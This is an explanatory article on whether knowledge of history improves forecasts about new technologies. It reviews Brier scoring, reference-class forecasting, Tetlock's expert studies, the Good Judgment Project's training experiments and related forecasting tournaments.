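# Does studying history make people better at judging unprecedented technologies?

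## What would it mean for history to improve judgement of a new technology?

People often judge a new technology by comparing it to electricity, nuclear weapons or an earlier scare that came to nothing, and they use the comparison to predict how fast it will spread and how much harm it will do. Since the 1970s, psychologists and forecasting researchers have studied when past cases help people judge correctly and when they mislead them. Most of the evidence concerns forecasts about elections, wars, prices and construction projects over months or a few years, and little of it concerns new technologies.

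Suppose two people who understand a new medical implant equally well estimate the chance that it will be in common use in ten years. One of them has also spent years reading about the telegraph, X-rays, asbestos and supersonic airliners, and so has broad case knowledge, meaning acquaintance with many past cases from different periods and fields. She puts the chance at 20%, and the other person puts it at 60%. In practice, the question is whether her reading is a reason to trust her estimate over his.

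Many people act as if studying history should improve judgement, and historians offer them predictions. In Noahpinion's *On the wisdom of the historians*, the economist Noah Smith points to the ancient historian Bret Devereaux. Devereaux has drawn on armies of the past to predict that Russian atrocities in Ukraine would harden opposition to the invasion, and on the Roman army to predict that the US military would do better under a different organisation. These predictions may be good, but readers can't tell from how much a historian knows whether historians are right more often than other people. To find out, someone has to check how often the predictions of both groups come true.

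### Keeping score

A forecast can be scored only if it gives a probability for a question that will have a definite answer by a definite date. For example, a forecaster could give the probability that at least half of a country's hospitals will use a new surgical implant by the end of 2036, whereas "the implant will transform surgery" is too vague to score and gives no probability. In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same well-defined questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known.

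The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. Lower is better. It comes from weather forecasting: Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing at the US Weather Bureau, where people had argued for half a century over how to tell a good forecast from a bad one. In its original, two-sided form the score adds up the squared gap for every possible answer, the "no" as well as the "yes". The woman who said 20% also said, by implication, 80% for "no". If the implant does not catch on, her score is

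(0.2 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

If it does catch on, her score is

(0.2 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28.

Her rival at 60% would get 0.72 in the first event and 0.32 in the second. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast that is certain and wrong scores 2, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.5 every time. Some researchers use a one-sided version that counts only the probability given to "yes" and runs from 0 to 1, so the same performance may score half as much in one study as in another.

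Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the lowest average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 20%, a person who keeps saying 20% will average 0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.32. Rounding down to 0% usually gives a better score on a single question, but the one miss in five scores 2, which raises the average to 0.40.

This score combines two skills, calibration and sorting. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Sorting is telling likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose twenty of a hundred new devices will catch on. A forecaster who gives every device a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average score of 0.32. Another gives 80% to twenty devices, of which sixteen succeed, and 5% to the other eighty, of which four succeed. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her average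 score is 0.14 because she can sort. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, point out that a forecaster can always make the calibration error as small as they like. They conclude that sorting is a sign of expertise and calibration is not.

Someone who reads many case histories might learn that roughly one new device in five catches on. That alone would bring her score to 0.32, even if she understood none of the devices. To reach 0.14, she would also need to have learned what distinguished the devices that caught on from those that didn't, and those differences would still have to hold today.

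### The inside view and the outside view

One in five is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class. A reference class is a set of past cases treated as the same kind of thing as the case being judged. Construction projects show how these ideas work and where they become hard to apply.

Suppose an architect expects a town's planned library to open 20 months after the council approves it, having added up the time needed for the foundations, walls, roof and fitting out. He is taking the inside view, which means judging a case mainly by its own details and the causes at work in it. The outside view means judging it mainly by how similar cases turned out. Oxford Global Projects (2020), in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, collected schedules for 112 building projects from around the world, including stations, offices,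 museums and concert halls. Six in ten finished late. The median project overran by 5%, which would mean 21 months for the library, but one in five overran by more than 68%, which would mean more than 33 months.

The council might reasonably object that it is not building a concert hall in another country, and it could restrict the class to the twelve British projects in the same data. Their median overrun is zero, and one in five overran by more than 29%, which would mean a total of just under 26 months for the library. Changing the class alone moves the pessimistic date by eight months. It isn't obvious which estimate to prefer. The British projects resemble the library more closely, but Oxford Global Projects regards 20 to 30 similar projects as a sound basis.

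Even so, a forecast based on a rough reference class is often more accurate than the architect's estimate. *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, describes a comparison on 420 completed building projects in Turkey, where adjusting estimates by the record of past projects gave more accurate cost forecasts than the conventional method. It also cites a study of Icelandic transport projects that found no clear reason to switch, perhaps because the ordinary estimates there were already fairly good. Critics add that a record of overruns shows planners the size of the problem but not its causes. That gap is tolerable for a library, but much less so for a new technology, where the causes themselves may have changed.

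The terms come from the work of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gives the standard statement of the idea, that people tend to treat each problem as unique, neglect the statistics of the past, and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios. The idea grew out of an embarrassing episode that Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘Inside View’*. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on decision making. After a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, to recall other teams at the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the current team slightly below average.

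The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view here a fluke and does not count it as evidence. Fox's own estimate is more relevant to whether history improves judgement. He knew the past cases better than anyone in the room, but the estimate he had written down a few minutes earlier was as optimistic as everybody else's. He did not use what he knew until somebody asked him about it. After he told them, the team carried on as before, even though their subject was good judgement.

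### What "unprecedented" can mean

All of this assumes that suitable past cases exist. People who call a technology unprecedented deny that, but they may be making any of three claims, and history can still be very useful if some of those claims are true.

People who call a technology unprecedented often mean only that some quantity has gone further than ever before along an existing trend, as when a battery stores more energy per kilogram than any earlier battery. Forecasters can then use past cases to continue the trend, a method known as trend extrapolation. This works until the trend changes, and the past cases may not show that a change is coming.

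Or they mean that familiar causes have come together for the first time. The shipping container joined steel boxes, cranes, lorries and ships, all of which engineers and merchants understood well. A student of history could have found precedents for every part, but much less evidence of how the parts would affect one another, ports, dockworkers and the location of factories.

The strongest claim that a technology is unprecedented is that it relies on a new kind of cause. Before 1945 every bomb drew its energy from chemical reactions, and the heaviest weighed about ten tons. Anyone who used all earlier bombs as the reference class would have given practically no chance to a single weapon with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. Physicists who reasoned from the energy a splitting nucleus releases came far closer.

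The atomic bomb was a new kind of cause only for some questions. There were centuries of precedent for judging whether a rival state would try to steal the design, or whether other governments would want a bomb of their own. So it makes little sense to ask whether a technology is unprecedented without saying for which forecast, and much of the dispute over AI's proper reference class depends on this point. A technology is unprecedented in the strict sense if no past case is an uncontested match for its causes and effects. New kinds of cause meet that standard, new combinations often do, and extensions of an existing trend hardly ever do.

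The word "unprecedented" also deserves some suspicion. Project planners insist that their project is different so often that researchers have named the habit uniqueness bias. Inventors and investors have incentives to fall into it, and so do people warning about a new technology.

### How history could help, and how it could mislead

The simplest benefit is a larger store of cases. Someone who knows that Concorde flew well for decades but never earned back its cost has in mind a possibility that an engineer impressed by a prototype may miss. With enough cases of one kind, she can also form a rough base rate and start from there. Studying many confident people who turned out to be wrong may also make her slower to be confident. That would be useful, since *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) credits intellectual humility with part of the success of superforecasters,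 generalists with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The tournament results it cites do not settle whether studying history makes anyone humbler.

Each of these benefits can go wrong. The recorded cases are not a representative sample. Gill and colleagues explain that the record has gaps because wars destroy documents, witnesses keep silent, and governments close their files for decades. Inventions that nobody adopted also seldom get a book, so a reader who estimates the success rate of new devices from published histories will probably put it too high. False alarms, by contrast, are overcounted, because a danger that people averted by heeding a warning later looks much like one that never existed.

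Knowing more history also makes it easier to find a false resemblance. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues expect the outside view, which predicts from the record of similar cases, to be more accurate in the long run, but they warn against grouping cases that don't belong together. Their example is a 2019 tournament question on whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. They would bet on the second forecaster, though they allow that a shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes be more accurate. Missile launches can be counted, but someone forecasting a new technology first has to decide what to count, and she can end up choosing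 on the basis of a vivid resemblance.

Finally, readers of history know how events turned out, and knowing the outcome tends to make events look more predictable than they were. This is hindsight bias, and professional historians are not immune to it. Reading many histories in which everything leads up to the result could make a person more confident in her foresight, whereas honest accounts of the confusion at the time would have made her more careful.

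So we can't work out by reasoning alone whether a forecaster who has read a lot of history deserves more trust. Her reading might improve her sorting but damage her calibration, by teaching her to spot promising devices and making her much too sure about them.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

In principle, it is easy to test whether studying history improves judgement of new technologies. A few thousand adults would be randomly assigned to three groups. One would spend a year studying past technologies, the failures as thoroughly as the successes, while another would spend the same hours on something equally demanding, such as chemistry. The third would learn no history and only practise looking up base rates, which would separate the benefit of knowing past cases from the benefit of remembering to consult them, the step Fox missed. Random assignment is essential because people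 who choose to read history differ from others in schooling, curiosity and other traits that might make them good forecasters anyway. All three groups would then give probabilities on the same questions about technologies none of them had studied, and the organisers would compare their Brier scores as the outcomes became known.

Showing that one forecaster is better than another can take hundreds of questions. Suppose the true chance of each event is 20%, and one forecaster always says 20% while another always says 30%. The first forecaster's score is better by an average of 0.02 per question, but luck typically shifts the difference on any single question by about 0.16. It therefore takes roughly 250 independent questions for the advantage to be statistically significant by the usual standard. It would be easy to write that many questions about minor products, but strictly unprecedented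 technologies are too rare, and the most important questions about them take decades to answer.

No one appears to have run this experiment, or a smaller version of it. In the nearest study, *Improved Learning in U.S. History and Decision Competence with Decision-Focused Curriculum*, Jacobson, Parker and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned tenth-grade pupils at a high school in the American Pacific Northwest to ordinary US history classes or to classes that added about 15 hours on decision making. The second group examined past decisions through the goals, options and uncertainties of the people involved, and in one lesson played steelworkers deciding whether to strike. Of the 278 pupils who sat all the tests, those with the added training scored higher on history at the end, with 26.0 correct answers out of 42 against 23.8. They also improved more on a test of decision skills, which covers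 overconfidence among other things.

That is an encouraging result for teaching decision making, but it cannot show the effect of studying history, because both groups studied it. Pupils in ordinary classes improved slightly on the decision test over the two terms, from −0.09 to −0.01 on a scale where pupils typically differ by about half a point. Without a group that studied no history, we can't tell whether this small gain came from the classes, from growing older or from taking the same test twice. Only two teachers taught the new course, so some of its advantage may have come from the teachers rather than the course. Nobody asked the pupils to forecast anything, and schools seldom do. In *Predictive history classes*, the blogger dkl9 complains that history pupils are tested on the same events they were taught, and proposes teaching the subject through prediction instead, an idea that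 has not yet been tested in a trial.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Forecasting tournaments let researchers check whether people who know more, or who use past cases more, score better, but the knowledge isn't randomly assigned. Other experiments do assign people at random, but to an hour or so of instruction in using base rates, not to the study of history. Researchers have also tested structured analogies, in which experts list several past cases and rate how similar each is to the case being forecast, and a fixed rule then produces a forecast from the past outcomes. Historians have also made predictions that can be checked. Old forecasts of technologies, many of them now due, and a shorter record of recent forecasts about AI bear most directly on new technologies, but the forecasters were never assigned to learn history or to go without it.

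The tournaments supply the most scores, but their questions differ considerably from judgements about new technologies. Karvetski and colleagues classed 15 of the 399 questions (4%) in one 2019 tournament as technology questions. Questions stayed open for 97 days on average. The two technology questions they give as examples asked whether a nuclear accident above a certain severity would occur that summer and whether Telecom Italia would announce a deal with a rival broadband company.

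## Do people who know more about the past forecast better?

Nobody seems to have tested whether forecasters who know more history are more accurate. Researchers have instead compared specialists with educated outsiders, and people who did well on a test of current affairs with people who did badly. These comparisons are relevant because a specialist in Soviet politics or nuclear weapons usually learns about many past cases.

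### Tetlock's 284 experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made the best-known comparison. On the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* page, he describes a series of small forecasting tournaments that began in 1984 and ended by 2003, in which a total of 284 experts took part. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes the experts as economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists whose work involved some forecasting. Tetlock asked them, for example, whether inflation would rise or fall and whether open war would break out in Korea.

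Jason Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes how Tetlock tested experts' forecasts. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and for sorting, which he calls discrimination. He also asked the experts about parts of the world they had never studied, so the same person could count as a specialist on one region and an outsider on another.

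Specialists did about as well as outsiders. According to CXO Advisory, an investment research site that reviewed the book, both groups beat university undergraduates, and the returns to extra expertise shrank quickly. The undergraduates did so badly that an 80,000 Hours interview, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, includes a question about why Berkeley students forecast worse than chimps throwing darts. Students differ from professionals in age and experience as well as knowledge, but it looks as if becoming well informed helps a lot and specializing beyond that adds little.

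Simple rules did better than either group. Many of these rules predicted only that things would stay as they were or that events would keep happening at their usual rate. Experts had trouble beating such rules on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Experts also gave too much probability to change, and CXO Advisory notes that specialists did so more than outsiders. This may be because specialists can think of more ways for things to change. Like Seymour Fox with his textbook committees, these experts knew the record but did not base their estimates on it.

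Historians forecast about as well as economists, political scientists and journalists, and a doctorate, long experience or access to secret information didn't help either. This is the book's most direct evidence on whether knowing more about the past improves forecasts, since the historians presumably knew more past cases than the economists did. But the evidence is thin, because everyone in the sample advised or commented on politics or economics for a living, and the economists must have known a fair amount of political history too. The comparison cannot show how a forecaster who knew none would have done.

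### The dart-throwing chimp

By Tetlock's own summary, the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance. In the popular version of these results, they were no better than chance, and the Journal of Accountancy told its readers that the forecasts were no more likely to be accurate than a monkey's darts. In a later paper, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues say that the book did not show this and complain that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts did.

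"Chance" here means a forecaster who gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third every time. This guesser gets a two-sided Brier score of 0.67 on every question. An expert who always gives 80% to the outcome she favours and 10% to each of the others scores 0.06 when she is right and 1.46 when she is wrong. If she picks the right outcome half the time, which is much better than one in three, she averages 0.76, worse than the guesser's score. She would have to be right about 57% of the time to match the guesser.

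An overconfident expert can know a good deal and still score no better than chance. Tetlock's experts were overconfident, and he calls this his book's major finding in an interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. According to a review of his later book, reprinted on the Iowa City Public Library's *Superforecasting* page, about 15% of the events to which experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not.

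The economist Bryan Caplan, whose research contrasts economists' beliefs with those of the public, admits in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005) that it would be easy to read Tetlock's book as a refutation of his own work. His main complaint is that Tetlock understated experts' accuracy by avoiding questions they would find too easy, which are the questions on which experts and the public would differ most. The outsiders were also highly educated, so a tie with them does not show that specialists are no better than the average citizen. As Collins says in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, experts are bad at forecasting, but other people are worse.

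Published figures for the study's size also differ. Tetlock himself gives 28,000 predictions, and *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) gives about 29,000, while the Journal of Accountancy and many reviews give 82,361. This is probably because each question called for three probabilities, and the large figure counts every probability while the smaller ones count every question. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,450, which is close to the smaller figures.

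### Foxes and hedgehogs

The experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on what they had studied. Tetlock used a questionnaire about habits of thought to classify them as hedgehogs or foxes, a distinction he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply one tradition's formula to every problem, while foxes know many small things, draw on several traditions and improvise when events change. The foxes were better both at calibration and at sorting likely events from unlikely ones.

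Expertise helped foxes a little, but the worst forecasts in the study came from hedgehogs with extreme views making long-term predictions in their own field. People with one big theory can apparently use extra facts to defend it, which makes them more certain but not more accurate. If so, reading a lot of history would make some people worse forecasters.

The questionnaire measured how people weigh arguments, not how many past cases they knew, so a fox who knows "many small things" does not necessarily know much history. A hedgehog who sees the same law at work in ten centuries of history could know more about the past than a fox who has read little of it but is quick to doubt it.

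### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Most of Tetlock's questions had an answer within five years, but he also asked a few people to look much further ahead. By 2022 he and his colleagues could score those forecasts. In 1988 and again in 1997, forecasters estimated how likely each of about 20 states was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verified test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that various states' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock and his colleagues classed forecasters who had worked or written on the subject as specialists. The rest were well-educated generalists.

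This table gives average one-sided Brier scores, which have to be doubled for comparison with the two-sided scores above. The base-rate column shows what a forecaster would have scored by giving every case the same probability, equal to the frequency observed later. This is a demanding standard because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: generalists | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: generalists | Borders: base rate |
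|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The specialists were clearly better than the generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, mostly because they were better at distinguishing the states that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. Over 25 years, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a state did go nuclear and 9% to the rest, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. The specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders.

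Tetlock and colleagues think the best explanation is that the science of building a bomb is well defined, whereas nobody has an equally good account of why borders change. They suggest that a few questions might be enough to reproduce the specialists' nuclear forecasts: whether the state has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances or treaties could calm that fear, and whether sanctions or aid could persuade it to stop. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces held most of them back, and that South Asia and North Korea were the places to worry about. The pattern of the forecasts suggests that most specialists shared this view and most outsiders did not.

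Knowing about past cases could well have helped the specialists here. Brazil, Argentina, Sweden and South Africa had all given up nuclear programmes, and someone who knew why would have had a fair idea of what holds a state back. If so, the specialists' advantage would have come from knowing what past cases had in common, not just from knowing many of them.

Tetlock and colleagues checked whether the specialists did better only because of easy questions about countries that any newspaper reader could rule out. The specialists still did better when only the states that actually went nuclear counted as hard cases, and when the list also included Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. Luck is harder to exclude, because only three states changed status in the whole period: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Some of these counted twice, since the question came up in both 1988 and 1997.

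The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses in the study. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only 15 of them were nuclear specialists. The researchers had no test of the specialists' knowledge, so they relied on people's reports of their own careers. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10%, which is too coarse for rare events. Of their answers, 65% were zero. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they accept that the years in question were fairly calm.

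Another possibility is that the nuclear specialists were simply better at handling probabilities. If a state has a 20% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance is 1 − 0.8² = 36% over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over 25 years. Most people raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer. The nuclear specialists came closest to the correct figures, although the overall difference between specialists and others was not statistically significant.

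The forecasts of nuclear war are the most instructive for judging an unprecedented technology. In 1997 nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and generalists put it at 13%. No weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated the scores for an imaginary history in which a nuclear war broke out before 2007. The specialists would then have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the generalists. Someone who has studied many crises that ended peacefully will tend to give disasters low probabilities, which improves her score until a disaster happens.

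### What a test of political knowledge predicts

These studies sort people by occupation, a crude measure of knowledge. A larger project measured knowledge directly. From 2011 to 2013, the research arm of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament on world events, and Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed 743 of its volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions. Before each season, the volunteers took a true-or-false test of current affairs, with statements on topics such as the border dispute between Armenia and Azerbaijan. They also took reasoning tests and answered questions about their thinking style.

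The correlations below run from −1 to 1. A negative number means that people with more of the trait tended to have lower (better) Brier scores.

| Trait, condition or habit | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| How often the forecaster updated a forecast | −0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Political knowledge | −0.22 |
| Intelligence | −0.22 |
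| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | −0.10 |

Political knowledge predicted accuracy as well as intelligence did. The two were largely separate, since people who did well on the pattern-recognition test knew only slightly more about politics than the others. Knowledge still predicted accuracy after Mellers and colleagues accounted for intelligence, open-mindedness, training and teamwork. The correlation between knowledge and accuracy was much weaker than the 0.59 given in one sentence of their paper. Their table shows that 0.59 is the correlation between the first year's knowledge test and the second's.

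A correlation of 0.22 is small. Of two forecasters picked at random, the one who knows more about politics will be more accurate about 57% of the time. The real link is probably somewhat stronger, partly because true-or-false tests measure knowledge imprecisely. Correcting for this would raise the second year's correlation from 0.20 to about 0.25. Everyone in the sample also had a degree and already knew a lot, whereas in Tetlock's earlier study the gap that mattered was between knowing little and knowing a fair amount.

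The volunteers rated themselves on a single scale from fox to hedgehog. Those closer to the fox end were slightly more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.09, which Mellers and colleagues did not count as significant. One self-rating is a much weaker measure than Tetlock's questionnaire, so this hardly overturns his earlier result, but it gives no reason to rely on people who call themselves foxes.

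These tests are of limited use here because of what they covered. Following the news helps in answering a question about a current border dispute, so someone who had read widely about the partition of Africa but had not opened a newspaper for a year might have gotten it wrong.

### Conflicts with the names removed

Specialists know about both past cases and the case at hand, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. For a 2007 paper on the value of expertise, forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong did so by disguising eight real conflicts so that nobody could recognise the parties and remember what happened. In one, artists occupied a gallery to demand more money from their government. Participants read a description and picked the decision they thought the parties had reached from a short list. Specialists could use what they knew about how such disputes usually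 end, but not inside knowledge of the particular dispute.

Expertise helped little when Green and Armstrong asked people to forecast decisions in conflicts. Experts chose the right decision 32% of the time and novices 29%, while picking at random would have been right 28% of the time. Experts with long experience were no more accurate than those with less, although the experts were confident in their answers. Asking novices to imagine 100 similar conflicts and estimate how many would end in each way did not help either, presumably because people who know no similar conflicts can only invent the frequencies.

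This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether general knowledge of past cases helps people forecast an unfamiliar one, and the result is discouraging. However, the paper compared only 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, so the margin of error on the difference between them is about 11 percentage points either way, and a useful ten-point advantage could have gone undetected. The experts also had no method for recalling and comparing cases, so the result doesn't cover structured analogies, which supply one and have been tested in separate experiments.

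### Social scientists on their own subjects

Researchers who study social change might be better at forecasting it, because they know both the theories and the past data. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments that tested this early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In May 2020, 86 teams of scientists received 39 months of American data on up to 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each political party, and racial and gender bias, and forecast each measure month by month for the next year. In the second tournament, that November, 120 teams received six more months of data and forecast the next six months.

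The organisers divided each team's average error by the error that a simple rule, predicting that next month will be the same as this month, had made on earlier data. A score above 1 means the team did worse than the rule had done on that data. The scientists' average score was above 1 on nine of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on eight in the second. That is a harsh standard, because the rule had been tested on calm years and the teams were forecasting a pandemic.

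Two fairer comparisons gave similar results. In the first tournament, the organisers collected forecasts from 802 members of the American public, who saw the same data. The scientists were more accurate on four measures and no better on the other eight. The scientists were also compared with three simple statistical methods, such as extending a straight line through past data. They were more accurate than all three on only one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second.

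About half the teams used no data, only theory or intuition, and in the first tournament they were no more accurate than the public. Teams that worked from past data were more accurate than the public, and simple statistical models did better than complicated ones. Teams also did better if a member had published research on the subject or had entered a forecasting competition before, but each of these factors accounted for 1% or less of the differences in accuracy. Confident teams were not more accurate.

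The pandemic makes this experiment more relevant to unprecedented events than most tournaments. Many forecasts in May 2020 stayed close to the last pre-pandemic figures and went wrong as opinion and mood shifted. The teams that entered both tournaments forecast the same later months twice, and their average error fell from 2.54 to 1.99 once they had seen half a year of pandemic data. So past data were useful even then, but the latest data were worth a lot more than theories built on earlier times, and forecasters have no such data for a technology that does not exist yet.

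### Why knowledge and accuracy go together

None of these researchers tested whether giving people more knowledge improved their forecasts. People who know a lot about politics usually enjoy following it, and the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters updated their estimates often and spent longer on them. Mellers and colleagues think some of the benefit of knowledge comes through this extra updating, but they allow that keen forecasters may instead pick up knowledge as they forecast.

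The same doubt applies to practice at forecasting. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* examined how well political scientists predicted damaging events in American democracy. They were too pessimistic. Those who had answered only one or two of the surveys were the most pessimistic and the least accurate, while those who had answered ten or more did better. Perhaps they learned from seeing their predictions fail, or careful people are more likely to keep answering surveys. Random assignment can settle such questions about training, but it can't yet settle them about knowledge of history.

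The correlations between knowledge and forecasting accuracy come almost entirely from politics, economics and social attitudes. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of studies that set the best generalist forecasters against specialists, found its conclusions heavily limited by a lack of data, and there is even less data on technology. The closest case is the spread of nuclear weapons, where specialists did have an advantage. But by 1997 a specialist could study more than fifty years of nuclear programmes, including several that governments had abandoned, while a person asked in 1935 whether anyone would build an atomic bomb had no earlier programme to study.

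## Does teaching people to use past cases make them more accurate?

Researchers can't randomly assign people to read history for twenty years, but they can randomly assign an hour of training in how to use past cases. The Good Judgment Project did this in each of its four forecasting tournaments between September 2011 and May 2015. In the correlations that Mellers and colleagues reported, training looked slightly less useful than political knowledge. But forecasters already had their political knowledge, while training was assigned at random, so the benefit of training can't be explained by keener or brighter people choosing to take it.

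### An hour of training

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, analysed all four years. The volunteers were mostly men, averaged about 40 years old, and two thirds had some postgraduate education. After a set of psychological tests, the project randomly assigned each of them to a trained or an untrained group, and those who came back the next year generally stayed in the same group. The volunteers chose among 100 to 150 questions a year that US intelligence agencies considered important, such as whether a no-fly zone over Syria would begin before a given date. The project paid them for taking part, regardless of accuracy.

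The training was an online course that took at most an hour. It taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened, to revise their estimates in proportion to new evidence, to average independent estimates, and to use statistical models where they existed. It also warned them about common biases such as overconfidence. The table gives average two-sided Brier scores, where lower is better.

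| Tournament | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The gain was modest but appeared every year. Based on the spread of scores, a randomly chosen trained forecaster would have beaten a randomly chosen untrained one about 66% of the time in the year with the largest gain and 58% in the year with the smallest.

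Chang and colleagues counted only forecasters who answered more than 30 questions, which could have biased the comparison if the training drove some weak forecasters away. In the first year, 152 untrained forecasters but only 119 trained ones passed this threshold. However, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) also found a benefit from the training in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, which covered nearly all of the 1,593 people who made individual or team forecasts that year.

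Their paper also shows that, in the second year, training helped people who worked alone most in a question's first week. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 in the first week and 0.26 in the last, while trained people averaged 0.42 and 0.24. A few weeks or months of news therefore helped much more than the training did. Someone judging a technology that does not yet exist is always in a position like that of a forecaster in the first week. In that week, however, trained members of teams scored slightly worse than untrained ones, 0.40 against 0.38.

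It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from past cases. In the first year the project tested a second course, called scenario training, which taught people to imagine several futures, question their assumptions, identify the main causes at work and consider the best and worst outcomes. It warned them against predicting too much change but did not teach them to look for reference classes. In Chang and colleagues' analysis, scenario training improved scores by 11%, about as much as the reference-class course. Mellers and colleagues (2014), whose analysis included people working in teams, found the reference-class course somewhat better. The untrained group took no course, so some of the gain could have come from any lesson that made people slow down and doubt their first guess.

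### Which parts of the training helped

From the third year on, the project taught ten principles under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The first six concern method:

- Comparison classes (another name for reference classes)
- Hunting for information
- Adjusting forecasts
- Mathematical and statistical models
- Post-mortems on past forecasts
- Selecting the questions that deserve effort

The other four concern politics. Forecasters were taught to know who holds power and what they want, learn the norms of institutions, consider other perspectives, and allow for wildcards such as accidents. In the first version of the course, the H stood for "historical trends", which forecasters were taught to use cautiously.

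Chang and colleagues illustrate the first principle with Iraq. Before the 2003 invasion, US intelligence agencies judged it highly probable that Iraq had programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and policymakers treated this as certain. At the time, seven countries acknowledged having nuclear weapons and an eighth probably had them, a base rate of 8 out of 194, or about 4%. Adding chemical and biological weapons raises it to 26 out of 194, or 13%. Among Middle Eastern countries alone, it is 3 out of 18, or 17%. None of these figures is close to certainty, and the analysts left no record of having considered them.

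The example shows the value of base rates, but also how knowing more history could have hurt. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. A forecaster who knew that could reasonably have chosen states that had recently used such weapons as her reference class. The base rate in that small class would presumably have been much higher, making her forecast worse.

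In the fourth year, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick boxes for the principles they had used. Chang and colleagues compared the average scores of the forecasts linked to each principle.

| Principle ticked | Explanations | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Selecting questions | 330 | 0.26 |
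| Know who holds power | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Hunting for information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Wildcards | 400 | 0.40 |
| Adjusting forecasts | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Norms of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortems | 88 | 1.04 |
| No box ticked | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Untrained forecasters | 6,622 | 0.49 |

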